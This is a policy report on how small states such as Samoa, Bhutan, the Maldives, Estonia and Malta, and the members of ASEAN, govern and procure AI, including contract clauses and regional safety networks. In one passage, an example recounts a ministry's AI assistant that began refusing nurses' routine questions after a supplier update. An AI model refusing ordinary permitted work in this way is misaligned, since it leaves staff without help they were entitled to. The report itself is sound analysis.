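Samoa, with about 220,000 people, is putting general digital systems first. In February 2026 it had a draft national policy on information technology for 2025 to 2030, a draft development plan that made digital transformation a priority, and a digital identity system under way. *UNDP warns that AI could widen inequalities* (Vaa, 2026) reports that the draft policy had passed validation, which means that those consulted had confirmed the text, not that the cabinet had adopted it.

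Samoa's government has discussed AI directly at least once, at a 2025 workshop on AI trust and safety held by its communications ministry and UNDP. Participants asked how Samoa could keep ownership of its digital technology. The draft policy also says digital services should respect *fa'a Samoa*, the Samoan way of life. These are useful beginnings, but neither gives an official any power to stop a faulty system.

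Montenegro and Kosovo may have to apply a complicated law before they have the staff for it. Montenegro has been negotiating to join the EU since 2012, and every new member has to apply EU law, including the AI Act. Kosovo applied in 2022 and is not yet a candidate, but an agreement in force since 2016 commits it to bring its laws gradually closer to the EU's. The AI Act requires each member, whether it has 620,000 people or 80 million, to name authorities that supervise the market for AI systems. Montenegro could save itself some trouble by deciding early which existing regulator will do this.

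Montenegro and Kosovo already have binding laws that apply to some uses of AI. Montenegro passed a data protection law in 2008. Kosovo passed its current one in 2019 and a cybersecurity law in 2023. These are general laws, but a privacy regulator can use them against an AI system that misuses personal records.

South Sudan has no comparable offer of membership as an incentive to govern AI. In 2021 its president issued an order on cybercrime and computer misuse, which had the force of law without a vote in parliament. Like Timor-Leste's planned cybercrime law, the order protects people more from online fraud than from their government's own faulty systems. South Sudan and Montenegro both scored low for policy capacity in Oxford Insights' 2025 index, which suggests that neither had a full national AI strategy at the time.

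### Do the plans cover dangerous AI?

Bhutan's strategy has the clearest list of dangers: lost jobs, intellectual property disputes, inequality, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, cultural erosion, false information and environmental damage. The list omits loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help build weapons. Lhadon (2026) reports that Tobgay came closer to these two risks in New Delhi, where he warned that technology without wisdom could outpace governments' ability to respond and might cause destruction. The strategy does not give anyone the job of acting on that warning.

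Bhutan's AI strategy covers incident response, but mostly as a use for AI and not as a plan for when AI fails. Bhutan wants AI tools that detect cyberattacks and help respond to them. It also wants to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and to add AI to its 2024 national cybersecurity strategy, which has no explicit provisions on AI. The AI strategy does not specify which office should receive a warning like the one OpenAI sent to Australia about Medicare.

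Testing is even rarer. The Maldivian prosecutors come closest, because their register requires an assessment of each tool before anyone uses it. But they assess whether a tool is fit for their own work and do not test the model for dangerous abilities.

These governments can defend leaving frontier risk out of their domestic plans, but not having an incident contact is harder to justify. Adding one would take one more line in a strategy and perhaps a rota of existing staff.

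### Do narrow rules advance faster than broad ones?

The table separates promises from results.

| Country | Announced or in draft | Adopted | Funded | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | AI bill, AI masterplan, 25 government uses by 2028 | Prosecutors' AI framework | Prosecutors' first AI contract | AI Lab; no AI on live prosecutions when last reported |
| Bhutan | AI governing body, domestic computing, Gelephu data centre | Civil service guideline, data governance framework | Digital projects in general, with no dedicated AI budget in 2025 | Prototype of the national platform under development |
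| Samoa | Technology policy and development plan | No AI rules reported in February 2026 | No AI budget reported | One workshop held in 2025 |

Shareef argues that South Asian countries made more progress in 2026 on narrow AI rules than on broad frameworks. Nepal's Supreme Court endorsed a policy that lets courts use AI but leaves writing judgments to judges, and Sri Lanka launched a framework for universities. Pakistan's national AI policy stalled after the cabinet approved it in July 2025. Bangladesh published a second draft of its policy in February 2026 and in November appointed a 16-member committee to write another. Both countries have well over 150 million people, so a shortage of officials cannot fully explain the delays.

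The Maldives fits the pattern. Its prosecutors finished a framework about three months after a readiness survey, although they had probably started preparing before it. The country's AI bill had still not reached parliament after more than three months.

Bhutan fits this explanation less well. Its strategy covers most of the economy, yet the government finished and published it. The Maldives' digital identity bill looks narrower than its digital transformation bill, but both entered parliament on the same day and went to committee together. The number of other institutions that have to agree may be a better explanation. The prosecutor general can bind his own staff with a signature. Bhutan's digital agency could publish a list of aims because the list took no money or powers from anyone. An AI law has to specify who may inspect a ministry's system and who pays when it causes harm, and each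 ministry has reason to resist. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on a few cases, several of which Shareef chose to illustrate his own argument.

Speed matters, but so does which agencies the rules cover. Good rules in the prosecution service don't help a family wrongly refused a benefit. But a social affairs ministry doesn't have to wait for a general AI law before it records which AI tools it uses, who approved each one and how an applicant can challenge a result. It could start from the prosecutors' register and change the headings.

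## What terms can a small state get from AI suppliers?

Small states can get advanced AI cheaply or for free, and Estonia has also obtained firm promises about what suppliers may do with its data. There is much less evidence that any small state has won the right to inspect a system, delay an update or get help when it leaves a supplier. These terms matter because if no law covers a government's AI system, the contract may be the only enforceable rule for it.

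### Decisions in the purchasing office

The central finding of *Small States, Big Signals*, UNDP's July 2026 report, is that governments make many of their most important decisions about AI outside their AI policies. Such a decision may come when a purchasing office accepts a supplier's terms, when a software update adds an AI feature, or when a civil servant without guidance starts using a chatbot.

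The eleven countries and territories in the study had all taken part in UNDP's trust and safety programme. Their governments had already agreed to discuss AI risks, so they may be more alert to those risks than other governments.

Decisions to adopt AI can easily escape notice. If 50 officials each take out a $20 monthly subscription, the government spends $12,000 a year, but each purchase is too small for a tender. A new AI feature in an office program a ministry already uses may cost nothing. Rich states have similar trouble. Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) includes a case study on the arrival of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in Ireland's justice department. The paper argues that procurement is becoming more burdensome without becoming smarter or safer. More paperwork for large tenders would not help governments review AI features added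 through software updates.

### Contracts before laws in Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean country of about 1.5 million people, is one of the eleven. It has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence but is still developing its national AI framework. According to UNDP, participants in the programme there pointed out that the government could set conditions for suppliers in its contracts without waiting for a law. UNDP also recommends practical guidance for public servants, which could cover free tools used without a contract.

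The main advantage of this approach is its timing. Before signing, a ministry can ask who tested the system and on whom, and decline to sign if the answers are poor. Once staff have built their work around the system, the supplier knows that leaving would be expensive.

Several institutions share oversight of AI in Trinidad and Tobago, which makes coordination harder. One ministry leads on AI policy, while a separate Office of Procurement Regulation supervises public purchasing. The country also passed a data protection act in 2011 but had not brought all of it into force more than a decade later. A purchasing officer with a question about sensitive records may therefore find no privacy regulator with the full powers set out in the act.

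This approach is still largely untested. No contract that uses it appears to be public, so it is too early to know which conditions suppliers accept. A contract also binds only the parties to it. If a ministry's faulty AI system refuses an applicant, she usually cannot sue the supplier under the ministry's contract, and that contract has no effect on the AI that a private bank uses to refuse her a loan.

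### Legal authority and practical control

Mohamed Shareef, a former Maldivian minister, argues that AI widens the gap between what a small state may legally decide and what it can control in practice. His paper on this won first prize at an ITU conference in July 2026. ITU (2026) says the conference chose its research papers by double-blind review.

Shareef divides sovereignty into three kinds and claims that no state can have all three at once. Individual sovereignty means people can find out the reasons for an automated decision about them and challenge it. National sovereignty means the government, rather than a foreign supplier, decides digital policy. Technical sovereignty means the country can check and change the systems it runs.

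He thinks AI makes the conflict worse in two ways. It can turn cameras and databases that officials used to consult occasionally into constant automatic surveillance, which runs faster than a regulator with three staff can review. It also makes the state dependent on models it could not build and often cannot move to its own computers. This dependence helps explain why small states ignore their own data storage rules.

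One illustration is a tender that no supplier could meet. The government wants a biometric identity system that serves every citizen, creates no capacity for surveillance, uses algorithms it can fully audit and costs less than half a million dollars. The choice is harder when the only cyclone-prediction model on offer is a foreign system that nobody in the country can inspect, because a minister who rejects it may have no early-warning system.

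The claim that a state can never have all three kinds of sovereignty is probably too strong. The imaginary tender fails partly because its budget is too small, and a government with a hundred times the money could come much closer to what it wants. In conference slides, Shareef makes the more cautious claim that strengthening one kind of sovereignty tends to weaken another unless the government adds safeguards. This version is easier to defend and more useful to a ministry, because it leads officials to consider which safeguards they can afford.

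### Shareef's five requirements

Shareef proposes five safeguards and wants ITU to turn them into technical standards. A ministry could also write them into a contract today.

| Requirement | Threshold | When he thinks it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Logs that show any tampering, and a portal that gives citizens access within 24 hours | Near term |
| Human review | A median review time of 72 hours or less, by an officer who can overturn the result | Near term |
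| Disclosure of components | A machine-readable list in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX | After suppliers build it into their systems |
| Notice of model changes | At least 30 days' notice, and a gap of no more than five percentage points on a fairness test | As small states gain bargaining power |
| Local storage and escrow | Data stored in the country, and a copy of the model held by a third party | As regional cloud services and bargaining power improve |

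Escrow means that a neutral company keeps the copy and hands it over if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Shareef wants the list of components to include the sources of the training data, the subcontractors that handle the data and the countries where those subcontractors work.

He describes the first two requirements as ready for use with free reference code, but his slides schedule that code for 2027 and 2028. A ministry has little need for it, because an ordinary database can record decisions and an experienced claims officer can review them.

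The thresholds need revision before they go into a contract. With a median of 72 hours, the ministry would still comply if 51 of 100 applicants got an answer within three days and the other 49 waited a year. A maximum of, say, two weeks would prevent this. Most people in the Pacific were offline in 2023, and a portal is little use to them, so the same record should also be available on paper at a government office.

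The fairness test compares true positive rates. For a benefits system, this rate is the share of eligible people whom the system approves, and the gap is presumably the difference in that rate between two groups. If the system approves 94 percent of eligible applicants in the capital and 88 percent on an outer island, the gap is six points and the system fails.

Small populations make this test unreliable. Suppose the true rate on the island is 90 percent but only 40 eligible people apply there. Chance alone could move the measured rate by about nine points in either direction, so the test could fail a fair system or pass an unfair one. The ministry would need about 140 eligible applicants from the island to reduce the margin to five points. It could pool cases from several years or several similar islands. For the smallest islands, it would do better to read every refusal.

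### A benefits system, clause by clause

The social affairs ministry in the earlier example buys a foreign AI system to screen claims for a cash benefit. The ministry receives 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 of them from eligible people. The system approves 92 percent of those people and wrongly refuses the other 640. Each of Shareef's requirements helps with a different failure.

| Failure | Clause that helps | Who can check compliance |
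|---|---|---|
| The system refuses a widow because the civil register has her old address | Decision records | The claims office, or an ombudsman if she complains |
| An official agrees with her but cannot change the result | Human review | An ombudsman who reads a sample of appeals |
| Refusals rise after an overnight update | Notice of model changes | A ministry analyst who reruns old cases |
| The supplier goes out of business | Local storage and escrow | The government IT agency, through a yearly practice recovery |
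| Someone discovers a flaw in a program that the system uses | Disclosure of components | The CERT, which can search the list |

The third failure is a reason to bargain for notice of updates. Suppose an update lowers the approval rate for eligible people from 92 to 87 percent, so that the ministry wrongly refuses 400 more people each year. With 30 days' notice, an analyst could run the new version on 500 old claims from people officials know to be eligible. The old version would refuse about 40 of them and the new one about 65. The ministry could then reject the update or put more staff on appeals before anyone lost a payment.

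The fairness test might miss this update, because if approvals fell by five points in every district, the gap between districts would stay the same. The contract should therefore also set a minimum approval rate for eligible people, and a maximum rate of payments to ineligible people so that the supplier can't meet the minimum by approving everyone.

Without a notice clause, suppliers can often change a model whenever they like. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* (2025) opens with a health ministry whose AI assistant began refusing nurses' routine questions after an overnight change. The contract let the supplier "update, suspend, or withdraw" the assistant at its discretion. The city is unnamed, so the story may be an illustration rather than a documented case, but many software contracts contain similar wording.

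A ministry can test for changes to an AI system instead of relying on the supplier to announce them. An analyst can send the same 200 invented claims through the system every Monday and compare the answers with the previous week's. If a screening model that normally answers consistently changes 15 of its answers, somebody has changed the model, the settings or the data behind it. The test takes about an hour, but the contract must allow test claims. The analyst should replace some of the claims each month in case the supplier learns to recognise them.

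Escrow is hard to use in practice. The supplier of a small screening model may agree to it, but a company that rents a frontier model from someone else has no copy to deposit. The ministry would also need hardware and somebody who could run the model. If a foreign government orders the supplier to cut off access, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, the same order might stop an escrow company from handing over the copy. A benefits office can protect itself more cheaply by keeping last month's payment list and a manual procedure.

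Small states should also add three requirements that Shareef's five leave out. The supplier should have to report any break-in or serious malfunction, pay for the harm it causes, and submit to a test before the ministry buys. Compensation is the hardest to collect, since a lawsuit in a foreign court can easily cost more than the whole contract. Withholding part of the payment is simpler. On a $200,000 contract, the ministry could keep 15 percent, or $30,000, until the system had passed a year of Monday tests.

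### What Estonia secured for its schools

Contracts for single systems rarely become public, so the best evidence about the terms small states can get comes from national agreements with AI companies. Estonia has published more about its terms than most. Its AI Leap programme, which began in schools in September 2025, uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for schools and universities, along with technical support and access for developers.

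The Innovator reports that both companies had to sign data management agreements. They may not train their models on students' data, and they must store the programme's data in agreed data centres. Riin Saadjärv, an education ministry official, said that Estonia had also negotiated with the French company Mistral, but its product was not ready. The ministry remains willing to negotiate with any European supplier that meets its criteria.

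Estonia also influenced how the product behaves. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes work with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' Estonian, which only about a million people speak. Researchers at the University of Tartu helped OpenAI adapt the app to ask students questions instead of simply giving them answers. A ministry buying AI for Tetum speakers could likewise offer expertise that the supplier lacks.

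The early results are mixed, and none of them measures learning. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI education report on a Korean developers' forum, gives figures from the programme's first year. Of 828 teachers who answered a survey, 794 used AI for work, and the 723 who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. But the students' learning app, ITI, scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents. Some respondents may have rated it low because it won't do their homework.

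In the same report, OpenAI warns governments that the number of accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluation that suppliers cannot veto. A small state negotiating with OpenAI could quote this recommendation and ask for it to be written into the contract.

### Malta's confidential agreement

Malta announced its agreement with OpenAI in May 2026. Anyone who completes a free AI course from the University of Malta can get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot (OpenAI, 2026). The government also offers Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot (Government of Malta, 2026). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority distributes the subscriptions.

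Malta's government has not disclosed what it pays for the partnership. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) reports that part of a €100 million fund for digital technology and AI went to it. The Next Web (2026) estimates that a year of $20 monthly subscriptions for all of Malta's roughly 540,000 residents would be worth about $130 million at retail prices. But by early November only about 50,000 people had applied for the course and 32,000 had finished it. Even if all 32,000 chose ChatGPT Plus, a year of their subscriptions would be worth $7.7 million at retail prices, and would cost OpenAI less than that to provide.

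In October an opposition member of parliament, Darren Carabott, asked the government to publish the agreement. Economy minister Silvio Schembri refused because the agreement contained commercially sensitive information, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. He offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. That allows some scrutiny, but privacy lawyers and journalists cannot check what the agreement says about data or safety. The government could black out the price and publish the rest.

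When a user's free year ends, they have to pay, switch to another service or stop. If a quarter of the 32,000 users kept ChatGPT Plus at the current price, they would pay OpenAI about $1.9 million a year. That is a modest sum for OpenAI, but it shows why a company may offer a country free access.

### Rwanda, Iceland and the question of exit

Rwanda, with about 14 million people, is too large to be a small state by the World Bank's test, but it has the same difficulty dealing with a far richer company. Its three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic gives government developers training, access to Claude and credits for using the models in their own programs. It also includes an earlier deal for 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. Anthropic will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria.

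*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes a shared commitment to responsible and human-centred AI. Neither side's announcement includes a specific safety test, a deadline for reporting incidents or terms for leaving, though the memorandum may contain some of these. Rwanda would also need a clear recipient for warnings. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that work in Rwanda revealed a need for better coordination on AI risks and on how officials escalate them.

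In November 2025, Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, began a pilot with Anthropic that gave teachers access to Claude. The contract does not appear to be public.

| Country and supplier | Company provides | State provides | Public terms on data or safety | Public terms on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: OpenAI and Google | Chatbots for schools; technical support from OpenAI | Schools, language experts, education researchers | No training on student data; agreed data centres | None known |
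| Malta: OpenAI | A year of ChatGPT Plus after a course | The course, distribution and an undisclosed payment | None; the government withholds the agreement | Free access ends after a year |
| Rwanda: Anthropic | Claude tools, credits, licences and training | Government developers and cooperation from ministries; any payment is undisclosed | General commitment to responsible use | Three-year term |

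A contract with an AI supplier needs an exit plan as well as an end date. The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* page gives the dates of the university's one-year contract with OpenAI, which was due to end on 5 December 2026. When staff with an older ChatGPT account under a university address join the service, ChatGPT offers to transfer their data. To prepare for leaving, a buyer should also secure its records in a format that another supplier can read, a few months of overlap between suppliers, and written confirmation that the old supplier has deleted its copies. A supplier can easily agree to these terms before it wins the contract, and has much less reason to do so afterwards.

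### Does a small buyer have any leverage?

Many officials would object that a very small state cannot demand any of this. Shareef himself writes that a national identity contract may be a "rounding error" for a global company and that it may attract only two credible suppliers. If both refuse a clause, the ministry must accept their terms or go without the service.

The other half of the objection is that a small state has little means of checking whether a supplier keeps its promises. *Coded Dependence* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Huawei usually either audits the infrastructure it builds abroad or hires a Chinese firm to do so. The audits leave out the supporting systems in China, and the buyer receives only the results that Huawei chooses to send. American suppliers do not normally let a small ministry inspect their models either. A small state must therefore mostly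 trust a supplier's promise not to train on students' data, although Estonia can invoke European privacy law, which allows fines of up to four percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Size may affect price less than one would expect. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the US government's central purchasing agency. The agreement removed a licence fee of $15 per user per month, halved the price of usage and extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California signed a deal in December with no fee per user and half-price usage. On these two points, California, with nearly 40 million people, got the same terms that OpenAI had already offered to even the smallest tribal government.

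That is a good argument for joint purchasing, in which one agency negotiates and many governments use the result. Removing a monthly fee of $15 per user would save a government with 1,000 users $180,000 a year. Shareef recommends collective bargaining through regional organisations. The American example is encouraging on price but is weak evidence about safety, because a supplier that wants more users has its own reasons to offer discounts. Joint buyers also have to agree on one specification, and if they all choose the same supplier, one failure affects all of them at once.

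Standard clauses require less organisation. tportal's *Novi standard?* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in 2026 to privacy rules for AI in classrooms and said it would apply them from 1 November to every school it has a contract with. Such a school on a small island could benefit without negotiating. Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing similar steps, while Google had not joined. Small states can also copy the model clauses for buying AI published by a European Commission network. No single text has worldwide authority, though, and Biometric Update (2025) reports that a UN working group found no universal standards on AI and human rights.

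Small states may also have leverage as showcases, apart from the revenue they bring. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said of the Maltese agreement that he hoped other countries would follow. A company that wants a whole nation as its showcase has something to lose if the talks fail, and Estonia's reputation for digital government probably helped it too. Countries that sign later will have less to offer in this way. An early signatory should ask for publication of the safety terms before the launch, while the company still wants the announcement.

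### Running a model without its maker

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid part of the bargaining problem. A ministry can keep the exact version it tested, so no supplier can change it or switch it off. It can also run the model during an internet outage. Shareef, a former minister, warns in *Deploying edge AI as sovereignty infrastructure* that AI in distant data centres is weakest when governments need it most, because cyclones and earthquakes often cut cables and power just as officials face urgent decisions.

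A ministry that downloads a model still needs someone to secure the computer, install fixes and decide when an old version has become unsafe. Most small ministries would hire a contractor for this and come to depend on the contractor instead of the model's supplier. The contractor would be easier to replace, because another firm could run the same model. Modular purchasing, which UNDP (2026) covers in its advice to small island states, helps in the same way. If the ministry buys the model, the hosting and the claims database under separate contracts, it can change one without rebuilding the others.

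An open-weight model can also be less safe in some uses. Its maker cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw a dangerous version that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. These concerns are serious for models that could help someone build a weapon, but much less so for a small model that sorts benefit claims on a ministry's own computer. For that job, the ministry should test the open model and the commercial one on the same past claims, and include the cost of the staff needed to run the open model in the comparison.

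## What does ASEAN offer its smallest and newest members?

ASEAN gives Brunei and Timor-Leste, its two smallest members, guidance on AI and the same formal say as Indonesia, which has about 285 million people. It does not yet provide anyone to test AI systems for them. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which leaders agreed to create in October 2025, had apparently not opened by early December 2026. ASEAN's AI guides are all voluntary, and among the least prepared members, only Brunei has a national text that the guides clearly influenced.

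### How a proposal becomes ASEAN policy

An AI proposal usually starts with a government willing to draft it. Officials from the member states discuss it in the Working Group on AI Governance, which supports the senior digital officials. The senior officials coordinate ASEAN's work on AI and prepare decisions for the digital ministers, who meet once a year. Only a few proposals go on to the heads of government.

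The safety network took this route. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), from MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, reports that the digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, and the leaders adopted a declaration in October. They left the ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

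ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can in principle block a text. This power is of limited use to a small administration that wants something added. An official who wants the network to test models in Tetum has to propose wording early, win over ten other governments and follow the text through several meetings. If nobody from Dili attends the working group, Timor-Leste's minister may first see the draft when the others consider it finished.

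Voluntary rules spare a weak administration from duties it cannot carry out. The digital ministers' joint statement of January 2026 (ASEAN, 2026) notes a set of AI recommendations designed as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". Each government can choose the actions that suit its priorities and readiness. But reading the recommendations and choosing among them will be hardest for a ministry without an AI specialist.

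### Two guides and a roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers released the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore in February 2024. The guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI for commercial and other non-military purposes, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and has a template for assessing a system's risks.

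Its most useful part for a small ministry is probably the method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system, based on how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Wrong refusals by the benefits system are not especially rare and can leave a family without food, so an official should approve every refusal. Software that sorts the same ministry's incoming post could run with occasional checks.

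The guide also has recommendations for governments, but they mostly concern training, research, investment in start-ups and public awareness. It sets no minimum requirements or deadlines for members. Timor-Leste could therefore do nothing and still comply, but it could get some benefit from translating the risk template into Tetum and Portuguese and attaching it to purchasing forms.

In January 2025 the ministers approved an expanded guide for generative AI. It covers risks such as deepfakes, false answers and leaks of confidential information. Its recommendations fall into nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and ways to show where content came from. These are closer to AI safety than the first guide's recommendations, but they require more institutions. If a country has no testers, its government can't arrange independent tests, though it can still choose an office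 to receive incident reports.

Both guides closely follow frameworks that Singapore had written for itself, so the smaller members benefit from work they could not have paid for. But Singapore designed those frameworks for experienced regulators and companies that employ compliance staff.

At the same meeting, the ministers approved the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs to 2030. Its readiness tiers and 40 criteria take more account of the differences between members. Tiers make sense because Laos should not have to follow Singapore's timetable. For the least prepared members, much of the work is gathering evidence. If one official needed half a day for each criterion, a single review would take 20 working days. Timor-Leste could save some of that time by reusing answers from its UNESCO readiness assessment. Timor-Leste had no vote on the roadmap because it joined ASEAN nine months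 after the approval.

### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. It is also meant to work with universities, companies and civil society, and to support the existing working group and senior officials without replacing them.

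None of the published descriptions gives the network power to inspect a model, order a company to fix one or hear a complaint, so it would not be a regulator. It would resemble a shared AI safety institute only if members gave it testers and computers. The network could still help a great deal. Singapore has already led an international exercise that tested models in ten languages, and the network could repeat it in Lao, Khmer and Tetum.

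The network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds that a council of senior officials would govern it. The opening date has slipped at least once. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected formal establishment by early 2026 in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025). After the leaders adopted the declaration, the Malaysian newspaper The Sun also reported that the office would start work in early 2026.

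| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Digital ministers endorse the project |
| August 2025 | Kao expects formal establishment by early 2026 |
| 26 October 2025 | Leaders adopt the declaration |
| January 2026 | Ministers endorse the declaration; Malaysia announces that Kuala Lumpur will host the secretariat |
| 18 July 2026 | Kao says formal establishment will come "within this year" |
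| Early December 2026 | No opening reported |

ASEAN's own texts are inconsistent on whether the network exists yet. In their joint statement of January 2026, the ministers called it "newly established", but six months later Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, described its formal establishment as still to come. Most likely, the ministers dated the network from the leaders' declaration, while Kao would count it as established only once it had a working body. The network does not appear to have published a work programme, a test or a list of staff. Officials may have done more in private, especially on the terms for the secretariat.

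It is also unclear who will pay for the network. The declaration left ministers to find a "sustainable funding model", and none has become public. Malaysia, as host, may well cover the office's costs. ASEAN's digital fund has already paid for an AI project, but nobody has announced that it will support the network.

The choice matters to small members because ASEAN's charter requires equal contributions to the budget of its main secretariat. If the network cost $1.1 million a year and its eleven members also split the bill equally, each would pay $100,000, or about seven cents per person in Timor-Leste and less than a twentieth of a cent in Indonesia. With that money, Timor-Leste could probably hire several local security officers. Contributions based on the size of each economy would be fairer, though the larger members might then expect more control over the work.

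Malaysia is also still building its own institutions. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that in late November the government was developing a national AI safety institute and a bill to set up an AI incident reporting system. The two projects could compete with the regional secretariat for specialists. They could also help it if Malaysia shared warnings from its incident reports with neighbours that have no such system.

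### Is Timor-Leste a party?

Timor-Leste joined ASEAN on the day the leaders adopted the network, and it is unclear whether it formally took part in the adoption. The declaration's opening on the ASEAN (2025) website refers only to "the Member States" without naming them. Another leaders' declaration from the same day and city, on money laundering, lists the ten older members but not Timor-Leste, perhaps because officials had finished drafting it before the admission.

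The summit's chairman's statement, also published by ASEAN (2025), suggests the same thing. In it, the member states welcome Timor-Leste as the eleventh member, urge it to accede to all of ASEAN's treaties and other instruments, and then record that they adopted the network. Read literally, the governments that welcomed Timor-Leste and adopted the network were the other ten. But chairmen's statements follow set formulas, so the wording is weak evidence about who adopted the network.

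Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten countries that will implement the declaration, without Timor-Leste. The tracker lists the same ten for the digital ministers' Hanoi declaration of January 2026, although Timor-Leste had been a member for almost three months by then and its minister was at the meeting. The treaty database of the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law does include Timor-Leste among the states for ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). The tracker's list may therefore be out of date, so it doesn't settle whether the AI Safety Network declaration covers Timor-Leste.

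The Hanoi text is the better basis for Timor-Leste's position. In it, the ministers agreed to strengthen their joint work on AI safety under the working group, with the network as a supporting mechanism. The October chairman's statement also welcomed Timor-Leste's full participation in all ASEAN meetings and mechanisms. So Timor-Leste may take part in the network, though no public document proves that it adopted the founding declaration.

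The declaration is non-binding, so it creates no legal duties for its parties. The practical questions are whether Timor-Leste will have a seat on the governing council, whether it must contribute money, and whom the secretariat should contact in Dili. A short letter to Kuala Lumpur could get answers to all three before the ministers approve a budget.

### Do ASEAN texts change national policy?

Brunei is the clearest example of a small member using ASEAN's guidance on AI. Its technology regulator published a national guide on AI governance and ethics in 2025 that cites the ASEAN guide. GovInsider's *Call for joint ASEAN effort to reap the benefits*, a report on a summit in Malaysia that August, describes Brunei's aim of aligning its approach with ASEAN's guidelines so that its rules work with its neighbours'. Brunei has good reason to do this, since it has under half a million people and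 few companies would redesign a product for it alone.

The citation shows that Brunei's drafters used the ASEAN guide, but they might have written something similar without it. Brunei has close ties to Singapore and could have borrowed directly from the Singaporean frameworks behind the ASEAN guide. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation also contains many of the same principles. Both the national and ASEAN guides are voluntary, so Brunei's adoption of one doesn't show that any ministry or company has changed how it uses AI. A completed risk assessment, or a project that officials altered because of one, would be better evidence of change.

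Cambodia offers weaker evidence of the ASEAN guide's influence. GovInsider reports that in August 2025 the government was working on a national AI governance framework, along with policies on data governance and cloud services. This work came after the guide, but also after the release of ChatGPT, which prompted similar work in countries outside ASEAN. The evidence would be stronger if the final framework cited the guide or copied its method for deciding on human supervision.

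There is no comparable public evidence that Laos has used the ASEAN guide. Laos chaired ASEAN in 2024, the year the guide came out, but Chua and colleagues found that it still had no published AI strategy in mid-2025. Hosting a year of regional meetings may even have delayed domestic work by keeping officials busy. Timor-Leste has no AI guideline either, but it joined ASEAN only a little over a year ago and could still use the ASEAN texts in its next digital strategy.

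Larger members have gone beyond the regional guidance. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, and Malaysia is preparing one. ASEAN's voluntary approach did not stop them, but ASEAN deserves little credit for binding rules it never required. The guidance probably has the most influence on a government like Brunei's, which has enough staff to adapt a text and good reason to avoid writing one from scratch. A government with fewer specialists may need someone to come and help adapt it.

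### Enforcement, inequality and meetings

Nobody can make a ministry follow ASEAN's guide, which is an obvious weakness. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* gives the usual defence, that the members have little in common politically or economically and a consensual approach lets the less developed ones catch up without premature regulation. It accepts the drawback that national approaches have diverged. Singapore has a toolkit for testing AI systems, while others have hardly started.

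ASEAN members can make binding agreements, but these take longer. They began negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in 2023 and signed it in November 2026. In CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026), Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, says the pact reflects members' differing readiness. The agreement is legally binding and includes AI, though Kao describes the AI part as cooperation. Three years is a long time in AI policy, and a treaty on AI safety would probably be harder to agree on than one on trade. An AI safety treaty would also do little for Timor-Leste unless it came with staff to carry it out.

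Inequality between members is harder to excuse, since reducing it is one of the network's purposes. MyDIGITAL writes that the network will account for members' different levels of maturity so that all can benefit. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) proposed starting with definitions and guidelines before moving on to training and pilot projects, and warned of conflicting interests and long deliberations. ASEAN already has two guides and a roadmap, so the network could reasonably skip most of the first phase and send trainers to the countries furthest behind.

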